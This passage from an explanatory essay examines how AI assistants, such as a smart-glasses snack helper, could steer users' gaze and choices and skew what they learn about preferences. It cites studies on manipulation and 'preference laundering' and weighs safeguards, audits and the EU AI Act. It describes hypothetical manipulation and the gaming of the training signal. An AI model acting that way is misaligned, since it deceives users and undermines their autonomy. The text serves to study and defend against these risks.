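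Later work has added more warnings than direct tests. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) reports on a model fine-tuned on the most-liked comments. The comments it wrote had a predicted engagement score of 7.25, compared with 2.20 for a model trained on random comments. These scores are only predictions, and the model learned by copying popular comments, without any reward for changing its readers. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) include subtle steering towards particular choices among the dark patterns they study in language models. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a personalised model could gradually shift its users' preferences in commercially or politically useful directions, and calls this "preference laundering".

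### Has any system done this with gaze?

No published study appears to show a system steering a person's gaze to improve its own training signal, but separate studies have built parts of such a system. *Adaptive 3D UI Placement in Mixed Reality Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a system that learns where to place virtual content around a moving user. Langerak, Christen and colleagues (2022) trained an interface to put useful items on a simulated user's virtual-reality toolbar without access to the user's goal.

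*Learning Cooperative Personalized Policies from Gaze Data* (2019) is the closest match. It describes a system that used reinforcement learning on eye movements to decide when to show or hide an object's label. The system supported people better than hand-written rules in a visual search task, and the researchers also applied it to grocery shopping. Because a label can attract the eyes, a system like this could in principle create some of the gaze it learns from. The researchers built this one to help people find things, and people's better performance in the search task is evidence that it did. If they had rewarded it for time spent looking at labels, it could have learned to show more of them.

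### The case for helpful steering

Suppose the wearer has told the assistant about a nut allergy. When they pick up the chocolate, the assistant draws a box around "hazelnuts" in the ingredients. The box moves their gaze and changes their choice, as they wanted. This influence also passes the test of whether the person would accept the reason for the change, and it is hard to imagine a version of the wearer who would object. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about teaching and therapy, where influence may be the main reason to use an AI system.

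The assistant still has to draw the right conclusion from the result. If it records "pretzels over chocolate", it may stop suggesting nut-free chocolate, which the wearer would love. It should record that the wearer avoids nuts and leave out the taste comparison.

An assistant meant to help could still bias the wearer. As in Conlon's experiment, true statements alone could be enough, for instance if the assistant pointed out the salt in the pretzels but never the sugar in the chocolate.

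### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is to prevent the assistant from learning preferences from any display it arranged to get a particular result. This breaks the feedback loop but discards most of the data, and an assistant that optimises every display would have no data left.

The developer could therefore have the assistant choose the highlight by coin toss on a random tenth of occasions, and learn only from those. As with randomised positions, the assistant would then find that the wearer prefers chocolate. Using a tenth of the data makes the margin of error about three times as large. Compared with always highlighting the chocolate, the random tenth lowers the average later rating by only about 0.03 points per choice if θ is 0.3, or 0.004 if it is 0.9. But the assistant shouldn't decide at random whether to show an allergy warning.

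A developer can also change the objective so that the assistant gains nothing from its influence. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive, for example by penalising influence or restricting what the system can do, from hiding it, by training the system as if its outputs couldn't affect certain things about the user. For the snack assistant, the developer could score predictions only on the random displays, so that highlighting the favourite on other displays wouldn't directly raise the score. This wouldn't prevent slower changes, since a month of seaweed crisps might make the wearer more predictable on random displays too. An objective that ignored all influence would also not reward the assistant for the allergy warning.

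The maker of the glasses could withhold gaze data from apps and pass on only what the wearer selects. An app then couldn't be rewarded for dwell time or identify wearers whose choices follow their gaze. But it would still control its own display and see the resulting choices, so the counting rule would still go wrong in the same way. Withholding gaze data would also rule out useful apps such as the reading assistant, unless the device analysed the data itself and shared only the result, such as that the wearer may be stuck on a word.

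Outside auditors could compare what people choose under the assistant's displays with what they choose under random ones. They would need about 4,900 choices to bring the margin of error down to 1.4 points, the size of the mouse effect. Averages can also hide targeting. If an assistant moves 2% of its users by 30 percentage points and leaves the rest alone, the average moves by only 0.6 points. Auditors would have to study the users most likely to be susceptible separately, which would require collecting sensitive information about them. They would also need the company's permission, and Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely give it for research that could damage their reputation.

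European law already covers extreme cases. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, so a learned policy could fall under it. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists misdirection and "temporal manipulation" among the examples of subliminal techniques, which suggests that hidden steering of gaze or timing could qualify. The Commission's guidelines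 are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* points out. Significant harm can be financial as well as physical or psychological. Hiding an allergy warning might cause it, but a highlight that leads someone to buy the wrong snack almost certainly would not.
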